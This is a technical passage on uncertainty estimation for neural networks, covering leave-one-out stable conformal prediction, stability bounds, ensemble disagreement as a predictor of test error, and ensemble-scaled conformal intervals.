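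Holding out data is a greater drawback when the dataset is small. Lee and Zhang (2025), in *Leave-One-Out Stable Conformal Prediction*, tested their method on house prices in 506 areas of Boston and on the progression of diabetes in 442 patients, with a 90 per cent coverage target. The method is the one-fit shortcut for full conformal prediction described earlier, with a separate stability bound for each point. They compared it with training on 70 per cent of the data and taking residuals from the other 30 per cent. For a network with one hidden layer of 20 units, both methods had coverage near the target, and the widths of Lee and Zhang's intervals varied less from one random split of the data to another.

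For networks, however, this coverage has been observed but is not guaranteed. Lee and Zhang proved a valid stability bound for non-convex losses, but it is far too large to use. Their bound for a convex loss is proportional to the number of passes over the data, which was 30. The non-convex bound replaces this number with a product over all the examples that compounds with every pass. With 400 examples, their step size of 0.001 and gradients that change by at most one unit per unit change in the parameters, the 30 becomes about 490,000. They therefore used the convex bound for the network, noting that networks are usually much more stable in practice than in the worst case.

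Exact refitting is also practical on datasets this small, since a network with 20 hidden units trains in seconds and a few hundred refits give the jackknife+ guarantee without a stability bound. Approximate leave-one-out methods are therefore most useful in the few cases where the data are too scarce to hold any out and the network takes too long to retrain even a hundred times.

### Ranking test errors

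Disagreement between networks trained with different seeds has good evidence behind it as a guide to where test errors will be. Jordan draws on a property that Jiang and colleagues discovered in 2021: of the images that 30 to 40 per cent of networks label "cat", about 30 to 40 per cent really are cats. Consider a problem with two classes, and a group of images that a share q of the networks assign to the first class. By this property, a share q of those images belong to that class. A randomly chosen network then errs on the group with probability

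$$q(1 - q) + (1 - q)q = 2q(1 - q).$$

The variance of the networks' yes-or-no prediction is q(1 − q), so the expected test error is exactly twice the prediction variance.

If the property holds and all seeds have nearly the same true accuracy, the variance of test-set error between runs should be close to the error rate divided by twice the number of test images. Jordan tested this formula on 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10, and it explained 99.6 per cent of the differences in variance between tasks. This supports the relation on average, but not at each level of disagreement separately.

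The relation concerns test error and cannot be transferred to training points, where networks that fit every label have neither variance nor error.

There is less direct evidence for regression. In Alaa and van der Schaar's comparison, nearly all the methods identified the largest test errors far better than chance, but none was consistently best. Kompa and colleagues found that for variational inference on MNIST, the average size of the prediction sets had a correlation of 0.9 with how far they had shifted the images, but they did not rank individual errors.

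A measure that ranks errors well can still give poor coverage, as the ensembles did, but held-out data can correct its scale. Let s(x) be the spread of an ensemble's predictions at x, plus a small constant to keep it above zero. Dividing each held-out residual by s at its input and taking the appropriate quantile q of the absolute values of these ratios gives the interval f(x) ± q s(x). The held-out guarantee of 1 − α coverage applies to this interval even if s is a poor measure of error, and the interval is wider where the ensemble disagrees more.
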